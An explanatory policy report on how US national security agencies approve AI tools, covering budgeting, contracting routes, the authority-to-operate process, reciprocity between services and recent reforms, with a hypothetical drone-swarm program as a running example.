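# How long national security agencies take to approve AI tools, and what this means for tools that rival states must share

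## The approvals an AI tool needs before an agency can use it

National security agencies are a government's armed forces, defence ministry and intelligence services. They want AI tools for common tasks, such as summarising documents and writing software, and for more specialised ones, such as steering drones. A private company can often start using a new AI tool on the day it comes out, but an agency usually cannot, because its officials must first agree that they need the tool, find money for it, sign a contract, accept the security risk, allow the tool onto a network, test it and release it to users. They must also revisit some of those decisions whenever the tool changes.

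The wait for approval most obviously affects the soldiers and analysts who want the software. It would also affect two rival states that wanted to share a tool, such as a device for checking compliance with an AI agreement, because each would have to approve the tool under its own rules. The fullest public record of such approvals comes from the US Department of Defense (DoD), or Pentagon, which the government has also called the Department of War (DoW) since 2025.

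### From a need to a contract

A purchase starts when a unit or command describes a job it cannot do well enough with what it has. A requirements office decides whether the need is real and worth paying for. The service then either asks for the money in its budget request, which Congress must appropriate, or uses funds it already has. Next, a contracting officer, who has the legal power to commit the government, signs a contract with a vendor. A program manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule, manages the later steps.

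Separate organisations have traditionally made these decisions, but the Pentagon has been merging them. In the Army, a portfolio acquisition executive is now responsible for requirements, contracting, testing and budget planning within one area of capability, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. These executives still report to the Army's Transformation and Training Command on requirements and to the assistant secretary for acquisition on development. Under the plan in the U.S. Army's *Army revolutionizes acquisition process to deliver warfighting capabilities faster*, each has a senior contracting official on staff with authority to award contracts. The Air Force gave its program executive officers the new title on 4 July 2026, according to AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026).

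The merger does not include security. The Pentagon deliberately keeps authority over cybersecurity with its chief information officer and authority over acquisition with an under secretary, so that pressure to deliver does not override security. As a result, the official who most wants the tool in use cannot approve its security.

### Approving a product and approving a system

An authority to operate (ATO) is a senior official's formal acceptance of the security risk of running a given system for a given mission. This official, called the authorizing official, grants or refuses the ATO after a process called the Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed and DoD (2022) set up for the Pentagon's systems. During this process, the program shows that it has put in place the required safeguards, called security controls, such as logging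 or encryption.

*Outpaced* (Carroll 2026), a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes who signs the approvals. US law makes the head of each agency and its chief information officer responsible for protecting the agency's systems. The Pentagon's chief information officer delegates that authority to the services and combatant commands, which assign authorizing officials by mission or technology. The Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen such officials. Contractors may carry out the assessment, but only a government official may accept the risk.

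An ATO covers a system in use, including its people, procedures and data. A product on its own can receive a different kind of approval. Many AI tools are cloud services, which run in a provider's data centre. For these, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's shared computing, issues a provisional authorization confirming that the service meets the Pentagon's rules for data up to a certain sensitivity. Under DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), the "mission owner", the program that wants to use the service, is then responsible for obtaining an ATO for its own system. The program can inherit the provider's safeguards, along with any risk the provider has not resolved. For unclassified services, much of the product assessment comes from FedRAMP, the government-wide programme for checking cloud services.

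The Pentagon grades cloud services by impact level. The current scale has four grades, with gaps in the numbering:

- Level 2 covers unclassified information that needs no special control, such as material already public.
- Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret.
- Level 5 covers controlled information that needs extra protection, including unclassified "national security systems".
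- Level 6 covers classified information up to Secret.

Missions classified above Secret follow other rules. Even within the scale, a system's level can be disputed. Levels 4 and 5 both cover controlled information, and the choice between them can depend on whether a system counts as a national security system. Carroll notes that some guidance lets a commander decide this, and that commanders tend to think their own systems are critical. Level 5 has more demanding and expensive requirements.

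Software or hardware that falls below the level of a system can avoid the full procedure through an "assess only" route, according to a leaflet for small businesses from the DoD CIO, the Pentagon's chief information officer. An assessor checks the item, and it becomes part of a system that is already authorized. This route might be open to an AI model that a program adds to an existing system, but not to a new stand-alone service.

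Carroll describes a hypothetical program manager who wants to field an AI-controlled drone swarm with Air Force, Army and Navy units. An Air Force official grants an authorization to operate (ATO). An Army official reviews the same file for nearly the same use, but dislikes the format, values different controls and declines to approve it, so the manager prepares a second file. Because the swarm also uses raw intelligence, the intelligence agencies become involved. Their authorizing officials, who get their authority from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, want a third file. The Navy still has to review the system after that.

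Reciprocity, one authority's acceptance of another's security assessment in place of its own, is supposed to prevent this. A DoD memorandum makes reciprocity the default for systems already deployed in the department. A component may test for conditions specific to its own environment but may not retest what another component has tested. If it thinks the earlier work was faulty, it must ask the chief information officer before repeating it. Carroll found that practice falls well short of this policy. Programs cannot search across the repositories that hold finished files, the original official must approve access by hand, and the second official has little to gain from trusting the first. Many programs therefore give up on reciprocity and start again.

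### Networks, tests and release

Before a system with a signed ATO can connect, the mission owner must also register the traffic that will cross the Pentagon's network, put the system on a list of permitted connections and apply for connection approval, according to DISA. It must also name a certified team to defend the system against attack. At levels 4, 5 and 6, data passes through a guarded access point between the military network and the provider, while level 2 users reach the service over the provider's ordinary internet connection.

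Security approval also doesn't establish whether the tool does its job. In developmental testing, the contractor and the government work together to find design faults and check that the product meets the contract. Operational testing checks whether it works in realistic missions, and an independent Pentagon director oversees this testing for designated programs. DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September 2026, also requires the service or agency to set measurable performance benchmarks for each AI capability, verify the results before deployment and keep monitoring them in operation.

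The Army then decides whether a system is safe, suitable and supportable enough to hand to soldiers, a step called materiel release. Portfolio acquisition executives have made this decision since July 2026. *Army Signs Streamlined MRP Aligning Authority with PAEs to Accelerate Capability Delivery* (McCallum, 2026) describes the six-month trial behind the change, which involved 26 programs, mainly for hardware or mixed systems. Programs that tried the new process chose the requirements relevant to them instead of working through a fixed list. The Army says this let a drone program called Launched Effects deliver more than eight months sooner. But McCallum leads the Army's materiel release policy, and the article gives no figures comparing these programs with the trial's control group.

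An ATO also expires. It can last up to three years, but a program with only one year of assured funding may get only one year. A significant change can send the system back to the authorizing official sooner, and nobody has defined "significant" precisely. As Carroll describes it, program managers must therefore choose between releasing an update and perhaps apologising later, and holding it back for months while users go without the fix. This is a bigger problem for software than for trucks. Programs on the Pentagon's preferred route for buying software must deliver new releases at least once a year, according to *Software Acquisition*, a guide from the Pentagon's acquisition university (DAU). A three-year approval will therefore normally outlast several versions of what the official approved. Continuous authorization is meant to solve this. The official approves a team's development and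 monitoring process, and updates that go through it need no new approval.

### Which steps can overlap

Much of this work can run in parallel. The compliance company Agency points out that NIST allows agencies to carry out the steps of the Risk Management Framework out of order after the first, preparation. Testing can also begin before the full ATO. An authorizing official can grant an interim authority to test, which Second Front, a company that sells a pre-approved software platform, describes as temporary permission to try a system without live data. In its September 2026 instruction, the Pentagon tells its components to test and run security scans continuously throughout development.

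Vendors can now do some security work before they have a contract. The Army opened a service called Project Gatekeeper on 23 October 2026. Mitchell (2026) reported in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* that vendors can submit code and test it against Army security standards before any solicitation. At launch, vendors needed a Pentagon identity card to log in, but the Army plans to open the service to the wider public. It also plans to add frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, to help with the checks.

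The overlap has limits. The DoD CIO warns that a commercial vendor cannot begin the ATO process without an interested Pentagon customer, so clean code alone is not enough to start. Much of what the authorizing official has to judge is how a particular unit will use the tool, with what data and under whose supervision, and a code scan cannot settle those questions. The unit cannot put the tool into live use until the official has made that judgment.

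### Why published durations conflict

Estimates of the time it takes to get an ATO vary widely. FedTech (2025) reports six months to three years for a first one, a range taken from the *Continuous Authorization to Operate Implementation Playbook* (2025) by ATARC, a technology research group that argues for continuous authorization. Second Front says the process can take up to several years, while other advocates of reform talk of an "ATO in a day". Some of these sources have a commercial interest, but the larger problem is that they are timing different things.

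Carroll identifies three starting points for measuring approval time. Program managers count from contract award, authorizing officials from the day a complete file reaches their queue, and contractors from the day they learn clearly what the official requires, which may be long after the contract begins. Suppose a program signs its contract in January, the contractor learns the full requirements in June, the complete file arrives the following March and the official signs in May. The program manager will report sixteen months, the contractor eleven and the official two, all correctly. None of these figures includes the time spent stating the need or finding the money.

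Claims of an ATO in a day, or in 90 days, nearly always come from programs that had already built automated testing and knew their authorizing official. A newcomer with an unfamiliar product first has to find an official with the right authority and time to spare, then get access to the internal websites that hold the forms. The reported time may also cover only an interim permission or a product approval, with the mission still needing its own ATO.

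For the August 2026 brief, Carroll searched public and internal government repositories for baseline data on ATO times and found no benchmark for the whole process or for any single stage. Individual offices may hold dates for their own systems, but nobody seems to have combined them into a common measure. MeriTalk reported that many defence agencies call the ATO the longest part of developing and deploying software, but this widespread belief is also based on experience rather than measurement.

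Carroll therefore worked qualitatively, from government documents, academic papers, congressional testimony, news reports and the experience of authorizing officials, program managers and contractors. A chart in the brief suggests that the early stages take a disproportionate share of the time needed for a first approval, but Carroll labels it notional. This method can show where people get stuck and why, but not how long approvals take on average or how much time any one reform has saved.

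Two new requirements may produce better figures on approval times. Section 1521 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 orders the Pentagon to set mandatory timelines for authorizations to operate (ATOs), give written reasons for delays and report on its decisions twice a year. The section exempts the intelligence agencies' own authorizing officials. The Pentagon's new software instruction requires each component to measure the full path from funding and contracting to operational use, not just the security approval. If components choose the same start and end points, outsiders could compare them for the first time.

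| Step | Who decides | Where the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| Stated need | The service's requirements office | A unit or command submits the need |
| Money | The service and the Pentagon in the budget request, then Congress | The service includes the purchase in its budget plan |
| Contract | Contracting officer | The agency publishes a solicitation |
| Product approval (cloud services) | DISA, often building on FedRAMP | The provider enters the assessment process |
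| Authority to operate for one mission | Authorizing official | Contract award (program manager); clear requirements (contractor); complete file (official) |
| Admission to a network | The network's operator, for example DISA | The mission owner applies for a connection |
| Testing | The service or agency, with independent oversight of designated programs | The vendor delivers a version fit to test |
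| Release to users | In the Army, the portfolio acquisition executive | The program presents its evidence |
| Renewed approval | Authorizing official | The system changes significantly or the ATO nears expiry |

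## Budgets and contracts

The Pentagon normally starts work on a budget more than two years before the year it will spend the money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). A unit that wants a new AI tool can sometimes pay for it with money it already has. Otherwise, it has to get the money through the budget cycle before a contracting officer can sign a contract.

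### From a need to money

The Pentagon calls its budget cycle Planning, Programming, Budgeting and Execution (PPBE). In planning, its policy chief oversees guidance on what the forces should prioritise. In programming, each service or agency drafts a five-year funding plan. In budgeting, it turns the first year of that plan into a detailed budget request, and in execution it spends the money.

Programming takes up much of the time. Services and agencies spend at least a year on their plans, according to the Commission on PPBE Reform (2024), a bipartisan body that Congress created to examine the process. Because the total is fixed, anyone who adds an AI tool must cut something else. The Pentagon's cost assessment office then reviews the plan, and the comptroller checks that the prices are right and that the service could spend the money in the year it asks for. The White House budget office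 typically receives the result in December. By law, the president must send the federal budget to Congress by the first Monday in February, about eight months before the fiscal year starts on 1 October.

Suppose a unit had asked in October 2024 for an AI tool that needed new money in fiscal year 2027. On the normal calendar, and with the stopgap law now in force, its wait would look like this:

| Date | What happens | Months since the request |
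|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The service adds the tool to its draft funding plan | 0 |
| Autumn 2025 | The Pentagon reviews the finished plan | About 12 |
| December 2025 | The White House budget office receives the request | 14 |
| February 2026 | The president's budget is due in Congress | 16 |
| 1 October 2026 | The fiscal year starts under a stopgap | 24 |
| 11 December 2026 | The stopgap expires | 26 |
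| February or March 2027 | A second stopgap, if Congress passes one, might expire | 28 to 30 |

A unit that thinks of the tool just after its service has closed the plan may have to wait up to a year for the next one. The total wait could then approach three and a half years, and no one would yet have signed a contract or assessed the tool's security.

### When Congress is late

The stopgap in the table is a continuing resolution, a law that keeps agencies running at roughly the previous year's funding when Congress has not passed a new budget. It typically bars "new starts", programs that Congress has not funded before. Fiscal 2027 is the 38th year in 50 that the Pentagon has begun under a continuing resolution, according to Hadley's *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold* (2026), which cites the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor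 of federal spending. Planners should therefore treat delays to new programs as normal.

The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had no new appropriations from 1 October to 12 November 2025. The Pentagon then spent eleven weeks under a stopgap that barred new research programs and faster production of existing items. After a second lapse, which lasted four days, full-year money arrived on 3 February 2026, four months into fiscal 2026. Congress never passed a regular defence budget for fiscal 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes that year as the first that the military had ever spent entirely under a continuing resolution.

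The same may happen in fiscal 2027. In September, *Space Force braces for stalled progress amid lack of full funding* (Williams, 2026) reported that Space Force program starts were already on hold until December. By the end of November, another stopgap was the most likely outcome, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). The administration had reportedly suggested 31 March as the new end date, while some Democrats preferred February. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported that Senate leaders took a first step on 3 December towards a package combining a stopgap with the annual defence policy bill, but that a full-year defence budget remained unsettled.

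Agencies can still buy some AI tools despite these limits. The Pentagon entered fiscal 2026 with $382.4 billion from earlier years that it had not yet committed and could still use for the purposes Congress had set. A program that already has money for software can probably add an AI model without a new start. This can depend on the military service, because the Commission on PPBE Reform found that some services apply the strictest reading of "new start" and others don't. Programs can also move money between purposes during the year, which is called reprogramming, but Congress has tightened the limits on this over the decades.

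Congress also sometimes provides large sums outside the annual cycle. In July 2025 it gave the Pentagon and related nuclear programs $156.2 billion that they can commit until the end of fiscal 2029. An AI project with a share of that money can start during a stopgap budget. This is a big advantage, but only for projects that senior officials have already chosen.

The commission recommended replacing PPBE with a simpler system that ties budgets more directly to strategy, and Congress later ordered the Pentagon to set up a team to oversee the commission's reforms. A faster internal process could shorten the first 14 months in the table. The Pentagon has little control over the remaining time, which depends on how quickly the White House and Congress act.

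### Routes to a contract

Once a program has money, it can choose among several buying routes. These routes follow different rules, and their advertised times start and stop at different points in the process.

| Route | Legal basis | Target | Time achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major weapon program | Title 10 of the US Code; DoD Instruction 5000.85 | Each program sets its own date | 132 months on average from program start to first usable capability |
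| Rapid prototyping or fielding | Section 804 of the 2016 defence authorization act; Instruction 5000.80 | Five years | Mixed; GAO gives no average |
| Software Acquisition Pathway | Section 800 of the 2020 defence authorization act; Instruction 5000.87 | Capability shown to work within a year of first committing money | Outside GAO's 2026 review |
| Other transaction for a prototype | Title 10, section 4022 | None in law | GAO's 2026 review does not time awards |
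| Defense Innovation Unit solicitation | Usually leads to an other transaction | 60 to 90 days to an award | GAO's 2026 review does not time awards |
| AI office's marketplace | Officials judge products in advance; the buyer chooses the type of contract | None in law | GAO's 2026 review does not time awards |

The 132-month figure comes from GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) and covers 43 major programs that have delivered. It measures the time from program start to "initial operational capability", when some units have a minimum usable version and can operate and maintain it. Another 17 programs have not reached this point and are scheduled to take 149 months on average. Such schedules tend to be optimistic. In 2024, GAO found that programs that had delivered took 11 years on average instead of the 8 originally planned.

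Even these averages leave out some of the worst cases. Fifteen of the 75 major programs have no reported date or a classified one. The average for delivered programs also excludes any that the Pentagon cancels before delivery. In late 2025, the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended canceling a ground control system for GPS satellites that had taken more than 13 years and $7 billion. Software was central to that program, so long timelines aren't limited to ships and aircraft. GAO had found in 2019 that leaving out users' feedback had produced a growing list of unfixed problems.

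Few AI tools need a program of this kind. A program counts as major if it costs more than $1 billion for research and development or $4.5 billion for procurement. A chatbot for office work costs far less and doesn't require building a vehicle. The averages matter more for AI built into a new aircraft or vehicle, because soldiers can't use it in the field until the aircraft or vehicle arrives.

Programs on the rapid route, which the Pentagon calls the middle tier of acquisition, aim to produce a working prototype or field a system within five years. The route works best when the technology is ready at the start. The F-15EX fighter, which entered with mature technology, reached full-rate production within five years. But 18 of the 40 programs that joined the route between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technology. Eight of those 18 are still on the route, and the technology in seven of them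 is still immature. The Army did not identify the critical technologies for its XM30 infantry vehicle until seven years after the vehicle joined the route. A commercial AI model's connection to a weapon or a secret database may be entirely new, even if the model looks mature because millions of people already use it.

The Software Acquisition Pathway has been the Pentagon's preferred route for software since March 2025, when the defence secretary told components to use it for all software development in weapon systems. Within a year of first committing money to the work, a program on this pathway must show that its software is viable and effective for operational use. That year does not include the budget cycle, and a successful demonstration can come well before most intended users have the software. GAO left the pathway out of its 2026 assessment, and two programs that moved onto it dropped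 out of the review, so GAO's figures can't show how often programs meet this legal target.

An "other transaction" is an agreement exempt from most federal purchasing regulations. Congress allows the Pentagon to use one for research or a prototype. If the Pentagon held a competition for the prototype and the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can buy the product in quantity without a second competition, which can save a lot of time.

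The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the military, often uses these agreements. It publishes a short description of a problem, companies reply with a brief pitch, and those with the best pitches submit a full proposal. DIU has advertised a target of 60 to 90 days from solicitation to award. The contract covers building or adapting a prototype, usually for one military customer. That customer still needs security approval and money to use the prototype widely.

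The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's AI office, has tried to do some of the contracting work in advance through its Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace. Companies submit a short video about their product, and if assessors approve it, any Pentagon buyer can negotiate a contract without holding a new competition. The buyer still needs money, and being listed in the marketplace does not give the product an authority to operate (ATO).

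DIU's figure in the table covers the time until the parties sign, while GAO's covers the time until troops can use the system. DIU's figure is also a target. The table therefore doesn't show that DIU is fifty times faster than a major weapon program. The fast routes do shorten the search for a vendor and the negotiation, but a fair comparison would need the time from DIU's solicitations to real use, and would have to include the projects that never reached use.

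### The January 2026 memo

The Department of War (2026) tried to speed up several of these steps at once in an AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026. The secretary told the CDAO to arrange deliveries with AI vendors so that the Pentagon could deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Meeting that deadline is to be "a primary procurement criterion" for future model purchases. A vendor that can keep military users on its newest model should therefore have an advantage.

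The secretary did not define "deployed" in the criterion, so a model could count as deployed once a few hundred people can use it on an unclassified network, or only once it works at every classification level. The vendor also controls only part of the 30 days, since the authorizing official and the network's operator must act too. The Pentagon can judge a vendor's promise of quick delivery when it compares bids, but it will need later deployment records to check whether the model was deployed within 30 days.

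To reduce the government's share of the delay, the secretary ordered a Barrier Removal Board to meet monthly under the Pentagon's research and engineering chief. The board can waive requirements not set by statute and pass other obstacles up for immediate resolution. Its targets include slow ATOs, contracting, hiring and testing, though a waiver could also remove a useful check. A problem that appears just after one meeting could use up the full period of the 30-day criterion before the next, unless someone acts in between.

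The secretary tells officials to treat the risks of moving too slowly as greater than the risks of "imperfect alignment". This could change decisions even where the rules stay the same, because authorizing officials and contracting officers have a lot of discretion. Those who used to worry about being blamed for approving a flawed tool may now worry that they will be blamed for delaying a good one.

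The memo can also change the Pentagon's own instructions, the order in which offices work and the use of money that Congress has left flexible, but it cannot appropriate money or lift the ban on new starts in a continuing resolution. The board cannot waive the legal duty of agency heads and chief information officers to protect their systems. It can waive some federal purchasing rules because they are regulations, but many of these rules carry out statutes on competition and pricing, which it cannot waive.

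Parts of the wider reform faced these limits from the day it began. One of the two companion memos that the Pentagon issued with the AI strategy gave DIU a larger role. But the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* explains that DIU's new legal status needed a certification to Congress. To get around the budget cycle, the same memo requires each portfolio acquisition executive to set aside money for quick upgrades. This requirement starts with the budget for fiscal 2028, which begins on 1 October 2027, almost 21 months after the secretary signed the memo.

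One provision might slow some purchases. It required the Pentagon to add "any lawful use" language to its contracts for AI services within 180 days, so that a vendor's usage policy could not rule out a lawful military application. Holland & Knight expects this to conflict with the safety limits that AI companies commonly place on their products. A company that won't accept the clause may negotiate for months or lose the sale, even if it could deliver the model quickly.

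Past reforms give some reason to doubt how much the January memo will achieve. GAO has repeatedly found that the Pentagon struggles to carry out reforms meant to deliver equipment faster, and the average time for major programs rose again in its 2026 assessment. Most of the programs it surveyed also reported problems with their acquisition workforce and said they were not refilling posts. It is too early to judge the memo by these figures because they mostly reflect earlier decisions, and large weapons are a poor guide to software subscriptions. Still, the Pentagon will need contracting staff to carry out the memo's order to sign contracts faster.

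Most of the Pentagon's three million staff got access to Google's AI models almost five months after the department announced a contract with the company, although the models were already on the market. The CDAO announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Google and three other AI companies on 14 July 2025. On 9 December, the department opened GenAI.mil, a site that gives its staff access to commercial AI models, with Google's Gemini as the first model. Small teams may have used Google's models sooner under the July agreement, and it is unclear from these dates which step took the time.

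## The authority to operate

A program with money and a contract still needs an authority to operate (ATO) before soldiers can use its AI tool on a real mission. Carroll illustrates this process with the hypothetical drone swarm, a commercial product that the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) wants to field with three military services.

The Risk Management Framework has seven steps, starting with preparation. In practice, the program must first find an official willing to take the case.

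| Step | What the program brings | What it leaves with |
|---|---|---|
| Find an official | A description of the system, its users and its data | An authorizing official with the right authority and some free time |
| Prepare | A request for that official's rules | Forms, instructions and access to the right websites |
| Categorize | A list of the information the system will handle | An impact level |
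| Select controls | The impact level and the national catalogue of controls | A list of required controls, usually several hundred |
| Implement | The list of controls | Working safeguards and evidence of them |
| Assess | The evidence and the system itself | An assessor's findings on the remaining risk |
| Authorize | The complete file | A signed ATO with an expiry date, or a request for more work |
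| Monitor | The ATO and the running system | Continuing evidence of security and, in time, a new application |

### Finding an official and learning the rules

The swarm's manager needs an official whose authority covers at least one of the three services, and the Pentagon has no accessible directory of such officials. The Air Force has an official for aircraft, the Army has one for security forces, and the Navy has one for research and development. DISA might also take the case, because every service could use the swarm's command software. The units that want the drones do not know who their own official is, so the manager searches internal websites and asks around.

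Even the right official may have no time for a new company's first product, because established programs with several years of stable funding tend to get attention first. The manager therefore has to "shop" for an official, which can lead programs to whoever asks for the least paperwork or judges risk least strictly. In Carroll's example, the search takes months and ends with an Air Force official.

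The manager then has to learn what this official wants. Each organisation writes its own procedures under the framework, and individual officials add their own forms and methods. One may want fixed templates that program staff upload by hand, while another may want a connection to a monitoring service and send assessors to read the code. The instructions are often on internal websites, and getting a login can take weeks or months. Some offices treat even the blank forms as controlled information.

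Learning the rules late also disrupts the contract, because a company cannot price requirements it hasn't been told about. According to Carroll, a 2021 GAO review of five weapon programs found that three had signed contracts with only vague cybersecurity terms, such as an instruction to comply with the framework. When the official later specifies what is required, the program has to amend the contract and take money from features that users wanted.

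### From an impact level to a signature

Categorizing the swarm takes little time, but it can add a lot of work later. The contractor needs an unclassified copy of the system for developing and testing updates, and that copy needs its own ATO. It might qualify for level 4, but the guidance is unclear, and moving up to level 5 halfway through is much more disruptive than starting there. The manager chooses level 5 to be safe, despite its heavier requirements.

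Next, the manager and the contractor go through the catalogue of controls and find several hundred that apply. The official agrees with the list and wants every control in place before signing. The manager would rather start with the most important ones and add the rest as the software develops, as modern software teams normally do. The official refuses, fearing that the program will stop spending on security once it is approved. Other officials accept a short list of critical controls, so the amount of work depends partly on which official handles the case.

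Implementing the controls means installing safeguards, writing rules for the people who use the system and collecting evidence of both. Software can produce much of this evidence automatically and keep it current. But the swarm's manager expects that the assessor won't recognise the software's output, and so submits ordinary documents instead. These may go out of date between the day the contractor writes them and the day the official reads them. The manager also has to copy security reports for the underlying cloud services by hand, because access restrictions prevent automatic transfers.

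A program can avoid much of this work by building on a platform the government has already approved, such as the Air Force's Platform One or Second Front's Game Warden. According to Carroll, an application designed for one of these platforms can inherit more than 80 percent of its required controls. The swarm does not fit these platforms well because it has to work in the field, away from the approved cloud.

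The assessor has one to two weeks to read the documents, interview staff and check that the system matches its description. This assessor has never worked with an AI system and asks for some documents that make no sense for an AI model, so the contractor cannot produce them. Explaining this takes weeks, and the assessment ends after about a month. Similar problems occur with older technology. Assessors have asked for physical hardware documents for cloud systems, and some struggle with containers, a standard way of packaging software. An assessor without the technical knowledge can complete the whole checklist and miss the real risks.

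The file then goes into the official's queue. An official may be responsible for hundreds of systems and have only a handful of staff. Months later, the official returns the swarm's file because it lacks a document that the manager overlooked or never heard about. The manager adds the document and waits again. The eventual ATO lasts one year because the program has no assured funding after that.

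Monitoring should now keep the official informed as the software and the threats change. The Pentagon has formally required continuous monitoring since 2014, but few programs do it well. It takes staff and automation, and the swarm's team did not build the automation earlier. Security centres that watch for attacks may also ask for administrator access to software they don't understand, and could break it. Most officials therefore look at a system again only when its ATO is about to expire.

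### What the reported times measure

In Carroll's example, the assessment takes about a month, while the search for an official and the wait in the queue each take several months. If real programs follow this pattern, most of the delay comes from waiting and missing information, and a faster security check would save little time.

The published figures for the whole process are mostly upper limits. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-2026 that an ATO can take as long as two years, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*. The article does not say when the two years start or how many programs wait that long. Stanley was also presenting a remedy, which gave him a reason to mention the bad cases. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How ’26 Defense Policy Bill Takes Aim at Speed, Ease of Technological Innovation*,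 from July 2025, gives a looser range, from months to a year or more.

The longest of these figures, 36 months, comes from an unnamed cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects, which Carroll cites. The firm works for several federal organisations, so the sample may include civilian systems. The survey covers only projects that involved the firm. These may have been harder than average, or expert help may have made them faster. Carroll gives no average, so the 36 months could describe a single project.

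The survey is more useful on causes. More than half of the projects lost time waiting for logins or access to websites, and respondents cited unclear or inaccessible requirements as one reason some projects took over a year. This matches the swarm's early history, although the firm's staff may notice paperwork problems more readily than weaknesses in their own work.

Carroll also reports that at least one DIU program found an official with a backlog of more than a year. That wait can come before the official accepts the case, so an official who starts counting when a complete file arrives would leave it out. Stanley's two years may or may not include such a wait, so adding a year for the backlog could count the same months twice.

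Without baseline data, the best guess is that a new company with an unfamiliar product should allow a year or more to get an authority to operate, and it could take three.

### Why officials delay

An authorizing official may have to answer for approving a system that an enemy later breaks into, but usually not for holding up a useful one for a year. Officials answer to their agency's chief information officer under a law that emphasises preventing breaches, and Carroll found no mechanism for holding them accountable for delays. They also do not pay for the controls they require. Asking for one more document is therefore safer for the official, even when it is bad for the mission.

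Program managers have nearly the opposite incentives. Their superiors judge them on delivering something visible on time and within budget, and good security is mostly invisible. Contractors also gain more from new features than from compliance work. The official knows this, and the ATO is the official's main way of making a program spend money on security. The official has much less influence after signing it. Demanding several hundred controls at once slows approval, but the poor record of monitoring afterward suggests that the official's concern about losing influence is reasonable.

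The troops who will use the tool have no formal role in the process. They are far more likely to suffer from a slow network or failing software than from a targeted cyberattack, so they would often accept more security risk in return for a tool that works. But it could be a mistake to consider only their preferences, because one insecure system can give an attacker a way into others.

The harm from delay is also harder to trace than the harm from a breach. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because fixes for known software problems were waiting for an ATO. The officer names no incident in the quoted remarks, and it would be hard to prove that the fixes would have saved anyone. After a breach, investigators can look up who approved the system. Officials would therefore have more reason to fear a breach than a delay, even if both did equal harm.

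### Why the Army starts again

Approving the swarm gets harder as more units want to use it. Reciprocity should let the Army reuse most of the Air Force's work, but the Air Force file mixes the swarm's own safeguards with those of the cloud provider and the Air Force unit, and the Army official cannot easily separate them. The Army and Air Force officials also accept different amounts of risk.

The manager can take the dispute to the Pentagon's chief information officer, but the Army unit cannot use the swarm in operations until someone resolves it. The manager writes a new file instead. This is sensible for the program, but it means the chief information officer may never hear about many failures of reciprocity.

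Some repetition is necessary, because an Army unit may train its operators differently or connect the drones to another network. Repeating work on parts that have not changed, such as the drones' encryption, is wasteful. Cloud providers face the same repetition. An Amazon Web Services employee told Carroll that the company builds the same services for its commercial, secret and top secret clouds, and that slow approvals can delay more secure designs in some of them.

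Carroll proposes automatic reciprocity for defined classes of system. An ATO from any military or intelligence official would let every service field the system, except in listed cases such as nuclear command systems. This would remove the swarm's second and third files, but it would also make shopping for an official more consequential, because the most lenient one could approve a product for the whole department. Carroll's safeguards are a standard set of critical controls and AI agents that continuously attack each system to find weaknesses. The brief rates automatic reciprocity as easy to introduce and the AI agents as hard, even though reciprocity depends on the agents.

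The Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory group, suggested a more radical change. Vendors would skip the security paperwork before approval and pay penalties if something went wrong. Carroll rejects this for military systems because a fine cannot recover secrets that an enemy has already copied.

### Which programs the reforms help

According to Carroll, most reforms help programs that already have an approval, while companies seeking their first one still wait. Continuous authorization is an example. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, popularized it in 2018, and the Pentagon set common criteria for it in 2024. A team has to monitor its controls continuously, defend the system actively and build security checks into its normal software work. Continuous authorization would spare the swarm's users from waiting months for a fix, but the program needs its first ATO before it can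 benefit. The swarm's team would also have to build automated evidence, which it had avoided to satisfy the first assessor.

The Air Force introduced a separate fast track in 2019 for applications that run on cloud infrastructure that already has security approval. A new company can use this kind of route if its product fits the infrastructure. The swarm's command software might fit, but the software on the drones would still need another solution.

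Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, announced a department-wide Software Fast Track in April 2025. It would use AI tools to shorten a process that takes months or years, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The announcement was a statement of intent, and its effect depends on which part of the process the tools speed up. If they speed up only the assessment, the swarm's approval would be at most a month shorter, because its assessment took a month. To save more time, the tools would also have to reduce the official's queue.

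The Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which the Pentagon announced in September 2025, covers more of the approval process. Its ten principles include automation, continuous monitoring, reciprocity and critical controls. An agreed list of critical controls would help with the swarm's first approval, because the manager and the official could stop arguing about whether all the other controls must be ready at once. Carroll wants the Pentagon to publish this list and to show which official covers each kind of system.

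The construct is still mostly a plan. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said in 2026 that work on the new approval process had begun and that reciprocity would be one of its foundations, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*. But reciprocity was already Pentagon policy when the swarm's imaginary manager had to start again, so the new process will need to change officials' practice as well as the policy. Davies's reported remarks included no figures on approval times.

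Section 1521 of the 2026 defence authorization act addressed the officials' incentives more directly by setting mandatory timelines and requiring written reasons for delay. Pentagon and service information chiefs must also set up an expedited review process for products seeking an ATO, according to AFCEA, a military communications association. An official who delays a review may now have to explain why, which gives the program manager some influence for the first time.

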